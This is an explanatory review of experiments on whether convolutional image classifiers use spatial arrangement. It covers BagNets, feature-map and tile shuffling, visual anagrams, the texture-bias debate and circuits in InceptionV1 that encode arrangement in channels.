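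BagNets can do well on ImageNet partly because small local features are enough to identify many classes. They recognise the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers in the photographs hold it up. They recognise book jackets by their lettering, and so confuse them with printed T-shirts. The exact strength of the evidence in each patch hardly matters. When Brendel and Bethge replaced the logits of the 33-pixel BagNet with 0 or 1, depending on a threshold, its top-5 accuracy stayed within 3 to 4 per cent of the original for some thresholds.

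Brendel and Bethge concluded that many ordinary networks at least partly follow a similar bag-of-features strategy. In one test they gave VGG-16, an older network with 13 convolutional layers, synthetic pictures that matched the original photographs in certain averages. For each pair of channels, the method multiplies their activations at every position and averages the products. Shuffling the positions of all channels together wouldn't change these averages, so they record which channels are active in the same place but not where that place is. VGG-16's accuracy fell from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent, while people found many of the pictures much harder to recognise. However, the averages come from hidden layers whose channels may already encode how smaller parts fit together, so the pictures can preserve those relations. The method also doesn't work for ResNets, and the evidence for a bag-of-features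 strategy was weaker in deeper networks.

### Removing arrangement during training

Fan, Xian and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Dependency of ConvNets on Spatial Information*, trained ordinary architectures from scratch while removing spatial structure from their later layers in two ways. Shuffling applies an independent shuffle before each chosen convolution. In ResNets it also shuffles the activations that bypass the convolutions, so that the network can't learn to rely on the bypass. Early pooling averages each feature map after an intermediate layer and replaces all later convolutions with fully connected layers, which receive only the channel means.

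The shuffle uses new permutations at every pass because a network can adapt to a fixed one. In *Position* (2025), a paper about measures of generalisation, a ResNet-50 misclassified 2.2 per cent of handwritten digits when the images were intact and 6.0 per cent when the same permutation scrambled the pixels of every image. When each image had an independent permutation, the error was 46.0 per cent. Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, also trained networks to restore images scrambled by a fixed pixel permutation.

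The table gives the accuracies Fan and colleagues found on 32-by-32-pixel images. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and Small-ImageNet is a shrunken version of ImageNet. The percentages are of layers, counted from the end of the network, or of blocks of layers in ResNet-50.

| Network and dataset | Unmodified | Last 31%, shuffled | Last 31%, pooled | Last 54–56%, shuffled | Last 54–56%, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
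| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 74.10 | 74.07 | 73.84 | 71.44 | 70.69 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 78.06 | 77.89 | 77.42 | 75.58 | 73.51 |
| VGG-16, Small-ImageNet | 46.59 | 45.15 | 46.05 | 40.20 | 41.01 |
| ResNet-50, Small-ImageNet | 61.87 | 60.39 | 60.08 | 55.04 | 54.95 |

Removing spatial structure from the last third of the layers lowered accuracy by less than two points in every case, but these layers had very little spatial structure to begin with. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) describes the standard layout of VGG-16, in which pooling halves the width of the grid after each block of convolutions. If Fan and colleagues kept this layout, the grid for a 32-pixel image was 2 by 2 in the last three convolutions and 4 by 4 in the three before them. The "last 31 per cent" of layers are the last four convolutions, so in three of them shuffling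 could only move activations among four positions. Fan and colleagues removed some of the downsampling from ResNet-50, because otherwise the final grid would have had a single position and shuffling would have done nothing.

On full-size ImageNet photographs, spatial information could be removed from far fewer layers without much loss of accuracy. Shuffling before the last convolution of VGG-16, 8 per cent of the total, changed its accuracy from 72.96 to 73.51 per cent. In ResNet-50, shuffling in the last of 16 blocks lowered accuracy from 75.47 to 74.68 per cent. In the deeper ResNet-152, shuffling in the last 2 per cent of the blocks lowered accuracy by 1.02 points, but pooling before the last 10 per cent lowered it by only 0.73. Pooling removes at least as much information as shuffling, so part of the loss from shuffling probably comes from the randomness it adds. The widely quoted claim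 that removing spatial information from the last 30 per cent of layers lowers accuracy by about one point therefore rests on results from small images.

Earlier layers depend much more on spatial arrangement than later ones. Shuffling 10 of VGG-16's 13 convolutions reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 57.05 per cent. Shuffling the pixels themselves, which leaves only separate histograms of red, green and blue, reduced it to 16.02 per cent. Fan and colleagues found that shuffling one layer reduced accuracy about as much as shuffling that layer and all later ones, so the later layers evidently couldn't recover the information the shuffle had destroyed.

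Cazenavette and colleagues also found that networks need to combine neighbouring positions, but don't need to learn how. They split each convolution into separate spatial kernels and 1 by 1 convolutions. When they trained only the 1 by 1 convolutions and left the spatial kernels at their random starting values, ResNets came close to their usual accuracy, even on ImageNet. These networks could still use arrangement, because a random 3 by 3 kernel responds differently when its inputs change places. Accuracy collapsed when they instead used kernels that copy each position, so that neighbours no longer mix.

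### Detection after shuffling

Fan and colleagues also trained two object detectors based on ResNet-50, one with a shuffle at the last layer before the box predictor. The shuffle lowered mean average precision from 50 to 34. The share of predictions with the right class but a badly placed box doubled from 14.2 to 28.4 per cent, while the share with the right class, regardless of box position, hardly changed (73.3 and 73.7 per cent).

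After the shuffle, 45.3 per cent of the detector's predictions still had both the right class and a good enough box. Some location information must have survived, probably because earlier layers had encoded it in which channels were active. Training with a shuffle encourages the detector to encode location this way, so it may have learned to do so because its maps had become unreliable. Guessing a typical box may also have helped with large objects. In the examples that Fan and colleagues show, the shuffled detector had trouble with small objects but placed some large ones better than the ordinary detector did.

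### Why shuffling only at test time gives a different answer

Fan and colleagues varied shuffling separately in training and testing for VGG-16 on CIFAR-100. They also tried a channel shuffle, which randomly reorders the channels but leaves each feature map intact. All the shuffles in the table affect the last four convolutions.

| Training | Testing | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 74.10 |
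| Independent shuffle | Independent shuffle | 74.07 |
| Independent shuffle | Ordinary | 73.74 |
| Ordinary | Independent shuffle | 23.49 |
| Channel shuffle | Channel shuffle | 67.56 |
| Ordinary | Channel shuffle | 1.04 |

A network trained with shuffled maps lost almost no accuracy, while the same shuffle lowered an ordinarily trained network's accuracy by about 50 points. Training with the shuffle shows how accurate a network can be when its maps are shuffled, because all the layers can adapt and the earlier ones can learn to pass on information that survives the shuffle. But this produces a new network, which may work quite differently from the ordinary one. In the face-and-car example, training with the shuffle could find network P, which ignores arrangement, but it couldn't show whether ordinary training produces P or Q.

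Shuffling the channels of an ordinary VGG-16 at test time reduced its accuracy to chance, so the network depends on which channel is which. Yet a VGG-16 trained with its channels in random order reached 67.56 per cent. That accuracy therefore doesn't show that an ordinary VGG-16 hardly depends on channel order, and the 74.07 per cent is equally weak evidence that it hardly depends on position.

The ordinary network's fall to 23.49 per cent doesn't measure its use of arrangement either, because an independent shuffle also destroys co-location and can produce activations that the later layers never received in training. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(A − B) at each position of a 2 by 2 grid, where A responds to fur and B to any texture. Fur is a texture, so in real images B is at least as active as A everywhere, and the unit always outputs 0. If A and B are both 1 at a single position and 0 elsewhere,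 shuffling them independently has a 3 in 4 chance of putting the 1s at different positions, which makes the unit output 1. The later layers were never trained on this output, so the class scores may change arbitrarily. The shuffle can therefore make the network seem to depend on where features lie, even though the unit doesn't compare positions.

A joint shuffle would keep A and B together and leave this unit at 0. It would still create neighbourhoods that don't occur in photographs, such as sky in the middle of an eye, and a 3 by 3 kernel might respond to them in ways that never came up in training. A joint shuffle therefore rules out changes in co-location as an explanation, but not unfamiliar activations. Separating the effect of unfamiliar activations from dependence on arrangement takes further controls, such as comparisons with equally unusual activations that leave the arrangement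 intact.

Newer networks lose less accuracy when their input is scrambled at test time, but this result has the same ambiguity. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) cut photographs into square tiles and shuffled the tiles. The networks had to choose among 16 broad categories. Each category had 50 images, most of which a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. The table gives the percentage of its original accuracy that each network kept.

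| Network | 3 × 3 tiles | 6 × 6 tiles |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 |
| ConvNeXt | 94 | 61 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95 | 65 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 |

The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, so the difference between 28 and 62 per cent must come from training. Modern training may have made the network less dependent on arrangement. It also alters the training images more heavily, which may have made artificial edges more familiar. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that the cuts between tiles can themselves affect a network, and that shuffled tiles resemble some of these alterations, such as Cutout, which covers part of a training image.

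The BagNets show that the tiles still contain plenty of usable information. A 6 by 6 cut leaves tiles about 37 pixels wide. That is slightly wider than the patches the largest BagNet uses to pick the correct class out of 1000, which it does 61 per cent of the time. ResNet-50 with basic training kept only 28 per cent of its accuracy on a much easier task. A lack of local evidence can't explain most of that loss, so the remaining explanations are the missing arrangement, the artificial edges, or both.

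## Do ordinarily trained classifiers use spatial arrangement?

Ordinary classifiers do use spatial arrangement, mostly over distances of a few dozen pixels, and some classes depend on it far more than others. Testing networks on shuffled photographs can't show this by itself, because the cuts between the tiles may also lower accuracy, so Burgert and colleagues tested the cuts separately. They shuffled the tiles of a photograph, took a strip two pixels wide along every cut, and pasted the strips onto the intact photograph. The result has the artificial edges of a shuffled photograph, but every tile is in its original place. The table shows what percentage of its original accuracy each network kept.

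| Tiles | Tile width (pixels) | ResNet-50, basic training: edges only | ResNet-50, basic training: shuffled | ResNet-50, modern training: edges only | ResNet-50, modern training: shuffled | ConvNeXtV2: edges only | ConvNeXtV2: shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 112 | 95 | 92 | 98 | 98 | 99 | 98 |
| 4 × 4 | 56 | 81 | 55 | 87 | 84 | 96 | 86 |
| 8 × 8 | 28 | 54 | 7 | 55 | 34 | 91 | 35 |

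With 8 by 8 tiles, ConvNeXtV2 kept 91 per cent of its accuracy with the edges alone and 35 per cent after the shuffle, so edges explain little of its loss. They could explain nearly all of the loss for ResNet-50 with modern training and 4 by 4 tiles. The loss from edges can't simply be subtracted from the loss after shuffling, because the pasted strips interrupt contours and don't match their surroundings, and so may do more harm than the cuts in a shuffled picture.

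The scoring rule also makes the losses look larger. Burgert and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 50 per cent. When they accepted the top-ranked category instead, the result for the basic ResNet-50 with 6 by 6 tiles rose from 28 to 36 per cent, so some of the original loss came from lower confidence in a category the network still ranked first.

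### Scrambling features instead of images

Scrambling feature maps avoids cutting the image. To do this, Farahat and colleagues built classifiers in two stages. They first trained a base network with a receptive field of 11, 23, 47, 95 or 227 pixels. They then fixed its weights, removed its averaging step and linear layer, and trained a follow-up network to classify images from the base network's final feature maps, which form a 28 by 28 grid with 1024 channels. The follow-up network uses 3 by 3 kernels and can combine features from nearly the whole image. Added to the 11-pixel base network, it widens the receptive field to 235 pixels.

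One version of the follow-up network was trained on intact maps and another on jointly shuffled maps. A third was trained on intact maps but had only 1 by 1 kernels, so it couldn't compare positions. This pointwise version controls for the extra layers, which might raise accuracy by themselves.

Farahat and colleagues used the Sketchy, Animals and ImageNet image sets. Sketchy contains about 75,000 hand-drawn sketches in 125 classes. The sketches have outlines but no colour or surface texture. Animals contains about 37,000 photographs in 50 classes.

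With intact maps, the follow-up network improved accuracy a lot on sketches when the base network had a small receptive field, and a little on the two sets of photographs. The pointwise version improved it only slightly on any of them. With shuffled maps, accuracy didn't improve on ImageNet or Animals, and it improved less on sketches than with intact maps. The ordinary follow-up network must have used arrangement, because it lost some or all of its advantage when trained on shuffled maps.

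This shuffle removes much more spatial information than the late-layer shuffles of Fan and colleagues, which reduce accuracy only slightly. The base network here has an 11-pixel receptive field, so nearly all combining of distant features happens in the follow-up network.

During training, Farahat and colleagues applied the same permutation to every image. A network with separate weights for each position could learn to undo this shuffle. That is much harder for a 3 by 3 kernel, because it uses the same weights everywhere, while the shuffle puts a different set of distant positions together at each place. The kernels could still learn combinations that ignore arrangement, such as wheels and a saddle somewhere in the picture. Evidently, either such combinations didn't help on ImageNet or the follow-up network couldn't learn them from shuffled maps.

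The two-stage design may understate how much ordinary networks use spatial arrangement. The base network learned to classify images by itself, so its features had to be informative without comparisons between distant positions. In a network trained as a whole, early layers can produce features that are useful only when later layers combine them.

Networks with larger kernels also have more weights, which might explain some of their higher accuracy. Farahat and colleagues therefore widened a network with an 11-pixel receptive field until it had as many weights as the 227-pixel one. The widened network still did worse on sketches than a regular network with a 15-pixel receptive field.

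Farahat and colleagues also shuffled maps only at test time, using follow-up networks trained on intact maps. Accuracy fell most on sketches, less on ImageNet and least on Animals. Exchanging only neighbouring positions reduced accuracy much less than shuffling the whole grid, which they took as evidence that the shuffling process itself did not cause the losses. However, neighbouring positions are only 8 pixels apart and often have similar content, so exchanging them also makes the input less unfamiliar than a global shuffle does. The Animals results are a better control, because a global shuffle creates unfamiliar neighbourhoods in those photographs too, yet accuracy fell relatively little.

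### Zebras and locomotives

Individual ImageNet classes vary widely around the average. Farahat and colleagues measured this variation with a scrambling ratio, a class's F1 score after a global shuffle at test time divided by its F1 score before the shuffle. F1 combines the share of a class's images that the network identifies with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. They included only classes with an F1 above 0.75 before the shuffle.

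With the 11-pixel base network, the ratios ran from 0.05 to 0.91 on ImageNet and from 0.61 to 0.96 on Animals. The most sensitive class lost 95 per cent of its F1 score on ImageNet but only 39 per cent on Animals. More extreme values are likely on ImageNet because it has twenty times as many classes.

Spatial arrangement mattered least for ImageNet classes such as rapeseed, brain coral and zebra, and most for classes such as water tower, electric locomotive and horse cart. A patch of stripes is good evidence for a zebra, but a small piece of a locomotive could come from many kinds of machine.

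Burgert and colleagues found a similar pattern in an ordinary ResNet-50 by shuffling 6 by 6 image tiles. Averaged over ImageNet's 1000 classes, relative accuracy fell to 24 per cent, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is the accuracy on intact images. Some classes lost unusually little accuracy, including zebra, corn, guacamole and stone wall. Zebra is therefore among the less affected classes whether the shuffle moves features or pieces of the image.

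A class can also seem independent of spatial arrangement because the base network's channels already encode that arrangement. Farahat and colleagues found high sensitivity to arrangement only when the base network's receptive field was small. The least sensitive classes were mostly the same across base networks, but the most sensitive ones changed.

The gain from the follow-up network is consistent with this. The follow-up network significantly improved F1 for the 20 most sensitive classes when added to any base network with a receptive field of up to 95 pixels, but for the 20 least sensitive classes only when added to those with receptive fields of 11 or 23 pixels.

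These differences also bear on whether ordinary networks work like BagNets. Farahat and colleagues compared which images the base networks treated as similar. For 400 images from each dataset, they measured how differently a layer responded to every pair, then checked how well these measurements agreed between networks. The smaller a network's receptive field, the less it agreed with the 227-pixel network. Agreement was lowest on sketches and highest on Animals. On ImageNet, the 11-pixel and 227-pixel networks agreed less about classes sensitive to scrambling than about other classes. A network that sees only small patches is therefore a poor model of how an ordinary network recognises those classes, even if its overall accuracy is similar.

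How much a classifier relies on spatial arrangement also depends on the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 separately on medical images and on satellite and aerial images. Shuffling tiles generally hurt these classifiers less than it hurt classifiers of everyday photographs. Removing colour hurt most of the medical classifiers badly, while the satellite and aerial classifiers depended more on texture. Many satellite and aerial classes, such as fields and residential areas, consist largely of repeated patterns.

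### Two animals from the same patches

An arrangement test can also compare two recognisable pictures instead of a normal one and a scrambled one. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi and colleagues made both pictures in each pair from the same 16 square patches. For example, one set of patches shows a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

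They made the pairs with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture matches a text prompt. At each step, the model estimates what noise to remove to make the picture look more like the first animal. It makes a second estimate with the picture's patches rearranged, this time for the second animal. The procedure puts the second estimate back in the original order, adds it to the first and updates the picture with the sum. Each picture is 256 pixels wide and divided into a 4 by 4 grid of patches, each 64 pixels wide.

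The configural shape score is the percentage of pairs in which a classifier names both animals correctly. With nine kinds of animal, random guessing would score 1 in 81, or 1.2 per cent. A classifier that completely ignored the order of the patches would score zero, because it would give the same answer for both pictures in a pair and the right answers always differ.

The test has 144 images, or 72 pairs, so one pair equals 1.39 percentage points. The table gives some of the scores as numbers of pairs, with approximate 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated by treating the pairs as a random sample. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer. Its supervised version was trained on class labels, and SigLIP was trained to match images with text.

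| Classifier | Pairs correct | Score (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9 pixels | 2 | 2.78 | 1–10 |
| BagNet, 17 pixels | 1 | 1.38 | 0–7 |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | 4 | 5.5 | 2–13 |
| ResNet-50 | 12 | 16.67 | 10–27 |
| ViT-B/16, supervised | 17 | 23.61 | 15–35 |
| ViT-B/16, SigLIP | 56 | 77.78 | 67–86 |

With so few pairs, only large differences are reliable. The supervised transformer got five more pairs right than ResNet-50, which is too small a difference to rank them. SigLIP's lead of 39 pairs over the supervised transformer is far too large to be chance. These two models have the same type of architecture and similar ImageNet accuracy (75.0 and 76.4 per cent), so the difference must come mainly from training. Across all 86 models that Doshi and colleagues tested, ImageNet accuracy predicted the score poorly.

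ResNet-50's 12 pairs suggest that it uses some spatial arrangement, but the two pictures in a pair also differ in small local details. New edges and corners appear where patches meet. Doshi and colleagues also cropped each picture to 224 pixels before testing, which removed 16 pixels from every side. A patch can therefore lose a quarter of its width at the edge of one picture but remain whole in the other. They also mention rotating the patches, which would change the direction of the edges inside them.

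BagNets can respond to all these details, but none got more than four pairs right, so small local clues probably don't explain most of ResNet-50's successes. However, BagNets only use regions up to 33 pixels wide, about half the width of a patch, so ResNet-50 might still have recognised an ear or a trunk that spanned two neighbouring patches, without comparing parts across the whole animal.

ResNet-50 may have got the 60 pairs wrong because the pictures look like black paint on a grey background, while most of ImageNet consists of photographs. These errors therefore don't show that it ignored arrangement. If it recognised 41 per cent of the pictures and its errors within a pair were independent, it would get both right in 17 per cent of pairs, which is its actual score. Counting how often it gave the same answer to both pictures in a pair would test more directly whether it ignores arrangement.

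Models probably differ partly because some have more difficulty with unusual images in general. Doshi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between the configural shape score and accuracy on noisy images. They interpret this as a benefit of processing whole shapes, but the same correlation would appear if some models were better at handling any unfamiliar image.

They also measured the cosine similarity between the models' activations for different pictures, which is 1 when two activation vectors point in the same direction. They used 60 pairs of pictures with the same patches but different animals, 60 with different patches and different animals, and 60 with different patches but the same animal. In ResNet-50, pictures with the same patches were the most similar at every layer, including the last. Showing the same animal made pictures slightly more similar only at the end. In EVA-CLIP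 G/14, a transformer that also got 56 pairs right, the animal began to affect similarity just after the middle layers, and by the end sharing patches made no difference.

Two activation vectors can be very similar and still differ in a way that decides the class. Suppose a layer produces the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) for two arrangements of the same patches. Their cosine similarity is 0.99, but a linear layer that subtracts the third number from the second gives 1 for one arrangement and −1 for the other. The similarity analysis shows that ResNet-50's activations depend mostly on patch content, but later layers could still use a small part that depends on arrangement.

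### Texture bias and its revision

In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues argued that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture. They made pictures with the outline of one class and the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and recorded which class a network chose. Doshi and colleagues report that a standard ResNet-50 typically chooses the texture in 70 to 80 per cent of such conflicts, while people choose the shape in about 95 per cent. If texture decides the class, a collection of small patches might explain most of what a network does.

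Burgert and colleagues object that these pictures don't isolate texture. The method that transfers the texture also transfers colours and pieces of contour. It fills the background as well as the object, so the texture covers more of the picture than the shape does. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

When Doshi and colleagues removed the texture from the background and left only the textured object, shape bias rose substantially across their 86 models, although the networks hadn't changed. The increase was about as large as the one from training networks on images with altered textures.

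Images with conflicting cues also measure which cue a network prefers, which can differ from the cues it relies on for ordinary images. Suppose elephant skin adds 3 to a network's elephant score, and a cat's outline adds 2 to its cat score. The network then classifies a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as an elephant. But if cat fur adds as much to the rabbit and fox scores as to the cat score, the network may still need the outline to recognise an ordinary cat.

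Burgert and colleagues measured reliance on each cue by weakening one at a time. They removed colour by converting photographs to grey, and reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths small variations but keeps strong edges. They disrupted shape by shuffling tiles. The basic ResNet-50 kept 92 per cent of its accuracy without colour and 80 per cent with reduced texture, but only 28 per cent after the 6 by 6 shuffle. People kept at least 98 per cent in the first two conditions and 76 per cent after the shuffle. The shuffle reduced accuracy more than the filter did for 88 per cent of ImageNet's classes. Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, meaning the contours of parts.

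However, the manipulations weren't equally strong. Burgert and colleagues measured how much of each cue survived, using local variation and fine detail for texture, and edges and brightness gradients for shape. By these measures, the bilateral filter left 52 per cent of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left 18 per cent of the shape. A network that relied equally on both cues could lose more accuracy from the shuffle because the shuffle removed more of its target cue.

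Two further experiments make the conclusion more plausible. A Gaussian blur, which left 35 per cent of the texture and only 66 per cent of the shape, gave similar patterns in the comparison of everyday, medical and aerial images. Burgert and colleagues also weakened two cues at once in everyday photographs. Accuracy was highest when they spared shape, lower when they spared texture, and very low when they spared colour. Some texture remained even when they spared shape, because they again used the bilateral filter.

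Part of the dispute is about what to call shape and what to call texture. Burgert and colleagues count a curved edge 30 pixels long as local shape, but the method Geirhos and colleagues used would transfer that edge along with the texture. Both results fit a network that relies more on structure at this scale than on the outline of the whole object. A higher shape bias doesn't necessarily mean that a network uses that outline better. Doshi and colleagues found that training with altered textures, adversarial training, and keeping only the strongest activations in each layer all raised shape bias but hardly improved the configural shape score.

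### When the task rewards arrangement

Convolutional networks can learn to use larger arrangements if their training rewards it. In *Configural processing as an optimized strategy for robust object recognition*, Jang, Sinha and Boix (2025) trained networks on patterns made of several handwritten letters. Classes differed only in their letters in the local task, and only in the layout of those letters in the configural task.

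In each test, a network received one example from each of four new classes and a rotated or resized picture from one of those classes. Its answer was the example whose activations were closest to those of the picture. Networks learned the configural task well once they trained on enough classes. Their accuracy hardly changed when the patterns contained letters that hadn't appeared in training, while accuracy on the local task fell sharply. The networks had therefore learned something about layout that didn't depend on recognising particular letters.

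Networks trained on the local task also became somewhat sensitive to arrangement, although the letters alone were enough to solve it. Jang and colleagues found that these networks partly succeeded on the configural task. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers moved the letters around at random during training. The networks trained without this random movement resemble the hypothetical network that checks for an eye above a mouth when the eye alone would do.

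When letters and layout both identified the class during training, networks learned to rely more on layout. In later tests, they did clearly better with layout alone than with letters alone. This probably reflects the task, since rotating or shrinking a letter changes its details but leaves the relations between letters much the same. ImageNet training favors layout less, because small patches already identify many classes.

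Face recognition is a natural task that also gives networks an incentive to use spatial arrangement. Nearly all faces have eyes above the nose and the nose above the mouth, so the distances between these features help to tell people apart. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* reports that an Inception and a ResNet trained on faces detected changes to the layout of a face as well as to its features.

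A network's internal sensitivity to layout is weaker evidence that the network uses layout. Early feature maps keep fairly precise positions, so moving an object changes them even if no later layer uses its position. In *The contribution of object identity and configuration to scene representation*, Tang, Chin and colleagues (2022) changed which objects a scene contained or where they lay, and found that the response to layout was strongest in the early stages of AlexNet, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161. In Jang's letter experiments, early layers responded more to individual letters and later layers more to layout. The later layers had to keep layout because the answer depended on it.

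### How far apart are the features that matter?

The results agree better when sorted by distance. The basic ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 83 to 28 per cent of its original value as the tiles shrank from 75 to 37 pixels. Tile edges account for some of this loss, but the pattern suggests that many of the structures this network relies on are a few dozen pixels wide, about a sixth to a third of the image.

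Sketch experiments by Farahat and colleagues suggest a similar range. Even for sketches, widening the base network's receptive field beyond 47 pixels square (about 4 per cent of the image) had only a limited effect. They concluded that networks use arrangement to build features of intermediate size, and found no evidence that the networks capture the shape of whole objects. This applies to the networks and datasets they tested, and the letter experiments show that convolution itself doesn't impose this limit.

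Features of intermediate size can be useful for recognising an object because very small features appear in many classes, while very large ones vary from picture to picture. To test this, Farahat and colleagues looked for the smallest crop each network could still recognise. They cropped an image to 75 per cent of its height and width at each corner, enlarged the crops to 224 pixels, and repeated this for every crop the network still classified correctly. Networks with larger receptive fields succeeded with smaller crops, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that these networks had more specific features.

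However, the enlargement favours those networks. After five rounds, a crop shows 24 per cent of the original width, magnified 4.2 times. A receptive field of 11 pixels then covers 2.6 pixels of the original image, while the 227-pixel field still covers the whole crop. Some of the difference would therefore appear even if both kinds of network had learned equally specific features.

The anagrams test a larger scale, because moving 64-pixel patches keeps most structure within a part but changes how the parts fit together. ResNet-50's low score and its mild loss from 75-pixel tiles both suggest that it relies less on relations across a whole animal than on those inside a patch. For classes such as locomotives, relations between neighbouring parts may matter more than they do on average.

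These distances correspond only roughly to object parts. A wheel may be 30 pixels wide in one photograph and 150 in another, so the same shuffle can leave one wheel intact and break up the other. A test that scaled its tiles to the size of the object would more cleanly separate relations within parts from relations between parts.

### What behaviour leaves open about circuits

A network can contain a spatially organised circuit even if shuffling doesn't change its answers. Suppose its tiger score is the larger of two values. One is 1 if there are stripes anywhere, and the other is 1 if the features of a tiger's face are in their normal arrangement. Shuffling a photograph of a tiger reduces the second value to 0, but the stripes keep the score at 1. The face circuit affects the score only when the stripes are hidden, so a test on ordinary photographs of tigers wouldn't reveal it.

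If the answers do change, several different computations could still produce them. Suppose ResNet-50 correctly recognises both animals in an anagram. One late channel might respond to the outline of an elephant, or many earlier channels might each compare two neighbouring patches and add a little to the elephant score. Both computations could give the same answers on all 144 pictures.

Doshi and colleagues could narrow this down for transformers by restricting attention. DINOv2-B/14 got 44 pairs right, but its score fell sharply when they let each patch in the middle layers attend only to patches up to two steps away. The score hardly changed when they blocked short-range attention instead and kept the long-range attention. ResNet-50 has no attention to restrict, and it builds up long-range comparisons through many small kernels, so we can't tell from its 12 correct pairs which kernels compare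 the patches.

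## How do networks turn spatial arrangement into channels?

A kernel that responds to one feature lying above another encodes their arrangement in the activation of a single channel, and this information remains after spatial averaging. Researchers have traced a few of these steps through a trained classifier by reading its weights. The weights show more directly than the classifier's outputs which features each kernel compares.

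Most of this work concerns InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which Zhou and colleagues adapted for class activation maps. Its middle layers include, from input to output, mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4b and mixed4c.

### A car from windows, a body and wheels

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes a channel in mixed4c that responds to cars. Its main inputs from mixed4b are channels for windows, car bodies and wheels. Windows excite it at the top of the kernel and wheels at the bottom.

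This example uses one column of positions and invented weights. At each position, the car unit takes the activations in the row above, the same row and the row below, multiplies them by the weights in the table, adds the products, subtracts 3 and applies ReLU.

| Input channel | Row above | Same row | Row below | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Car body | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
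| Wheels | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the column has five positions, with windows at the second, the body at the third and wheels at the fourth, each with an activation of 1. At the third position, the weighted inputs add up to 2 + 1 + 2 = 5, so the unit outputs 2. It outputs 0 everywhere else, so its mean is 0.4. If the car is upside down, the wheels are second and the windows fourth. The weighted inputs at the third position then add up to −1, and the unit outputs 0 at every position.

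The windows, body and wheels channels each have a mean of 0.2 whether the car is upright or inverted, so their means can't distinguish the two orientations. One layer later, the mean of the car channel differs between them.

An interpreter who reduced each kernel to one number would miss this. The sums in the last column show that windows, bodies and wheels all excite the car unit. A unit that detects upside-down cars would have the same sums, because its kernels are the same ones flipped. The sums predict only the unit's mean before the ReLU, which is −2 for both cars.

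Adding up the weights can also hide a connection completely. If the window weights were 2 above and −2 below, they would add up to 0, and a table of sums would show no connection between windows and cars. Squaring the weights before adding them avoids the cancellation, but it removes the distinction between excitation and inhibition and still doesn't show where the windows have to be.

Even the full kernels are only approximate for many channels in InceptionV1. The network often applies a 1 by 1 convolution to reduce the number of channels before a 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 convolution. Olah and colleagues multiply the two sets of weights to get one kernel for each pair of channels, but this leaves out the ReLU between the two convolutions.

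The car feature first has its own channel, but in the next layer InceptionV1 spreads it over several channels that respond mainly to other things, especially dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition. They suggest that it lets the network use fewer channels, since later layers can still separate the two features as long as cars and dogs don't appear together. In a photograph with both, a channel's mean adds the car's contribution to the dog's, but the position vectors can still separate them if the car and the dog are in different parts of the picture.

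### Dog heads that face left or right

InceptionV1 also has two mirrored sets of channels for dog heads, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. They run in parallel over three layers and inhibit each other at each step. Later channels respond to heads facing either way.

Some of the channels in between detect a head together with a neck. Their kernels have positive weights for the head only on the side of the neck where the head should be. When the network later combines the two directions, the positive weights for left-facing and right-facing heads extend from the centre of the kernel to different sides, so that the snouts end up at the same point.

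Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training didn't produce something simpler, such as a channel that responds to eyes, fur and a snout in any order. But they note that some parts of a head influence the final channels through more direct connections that bypass the left and right pathways. The final channels may therefore respond to some extent to a jumble of parts.

The circuit shows how a network can encode arrangement and later discard some of it. The mean of a channel that detects right-facing heads depends on which way the head faces. The mean of a later channel that detects heads facing either way doesn't depend on direction, but it can still depend on whether the parts were arranged as a head.

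Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, reports that removing the channel for right-facing heads with necks made the network misclassify right-facing animals. This is better evidence than the weights alone because it links the channel to the network's classifications. Error rates for left-facing and right-facing animals, with and without the channel, would show how specific the effect is.

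### Curves from smaller curves

The most thoroughly studied example is a family of ten channels in mixed3b that detect curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each in a different orientation. InceptionV1 builds them mainly from lines and smaller curves in mixed3a.

A 5 by 5 kernel connects each small-curve channel to each large-curve channel. If both channels respond most strongly to the same orientation, the positive weights form an arc across the kernel, and the weights around it are negative or close to zero. The large-curve channel therefore responds most when small curves lie along the arc, roughly tangent to it. Small curves of the opposite orientation inhibit the large-curve channel at the same points. If the two channels' orientations differ slightly, the weights are often larger on the side of the arc where the small curve fits better.

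Summing the 25 weights would show that similar orientations excite the channel and opposite ones inhibit it, but not that the weights form an arc. From the sums alone, we would expect five small curves stacked behind one another to excite the channel as much as five placed end to end.

Other shapes depend on how curves fit together. If four arcs form a circle, swapping the top arc with the bottom one and the left arc with the right one, without rotating them, makes all four bulge towards the centre, like the sides of a four-pointed star. A channel that detects one of these arcs has the same mean for both figures, at least if the arcs are far enough apart. But InceptionV1 also has separate channels for circles and for curves that face away from a common centre, and the means of those channels differ between the figures.

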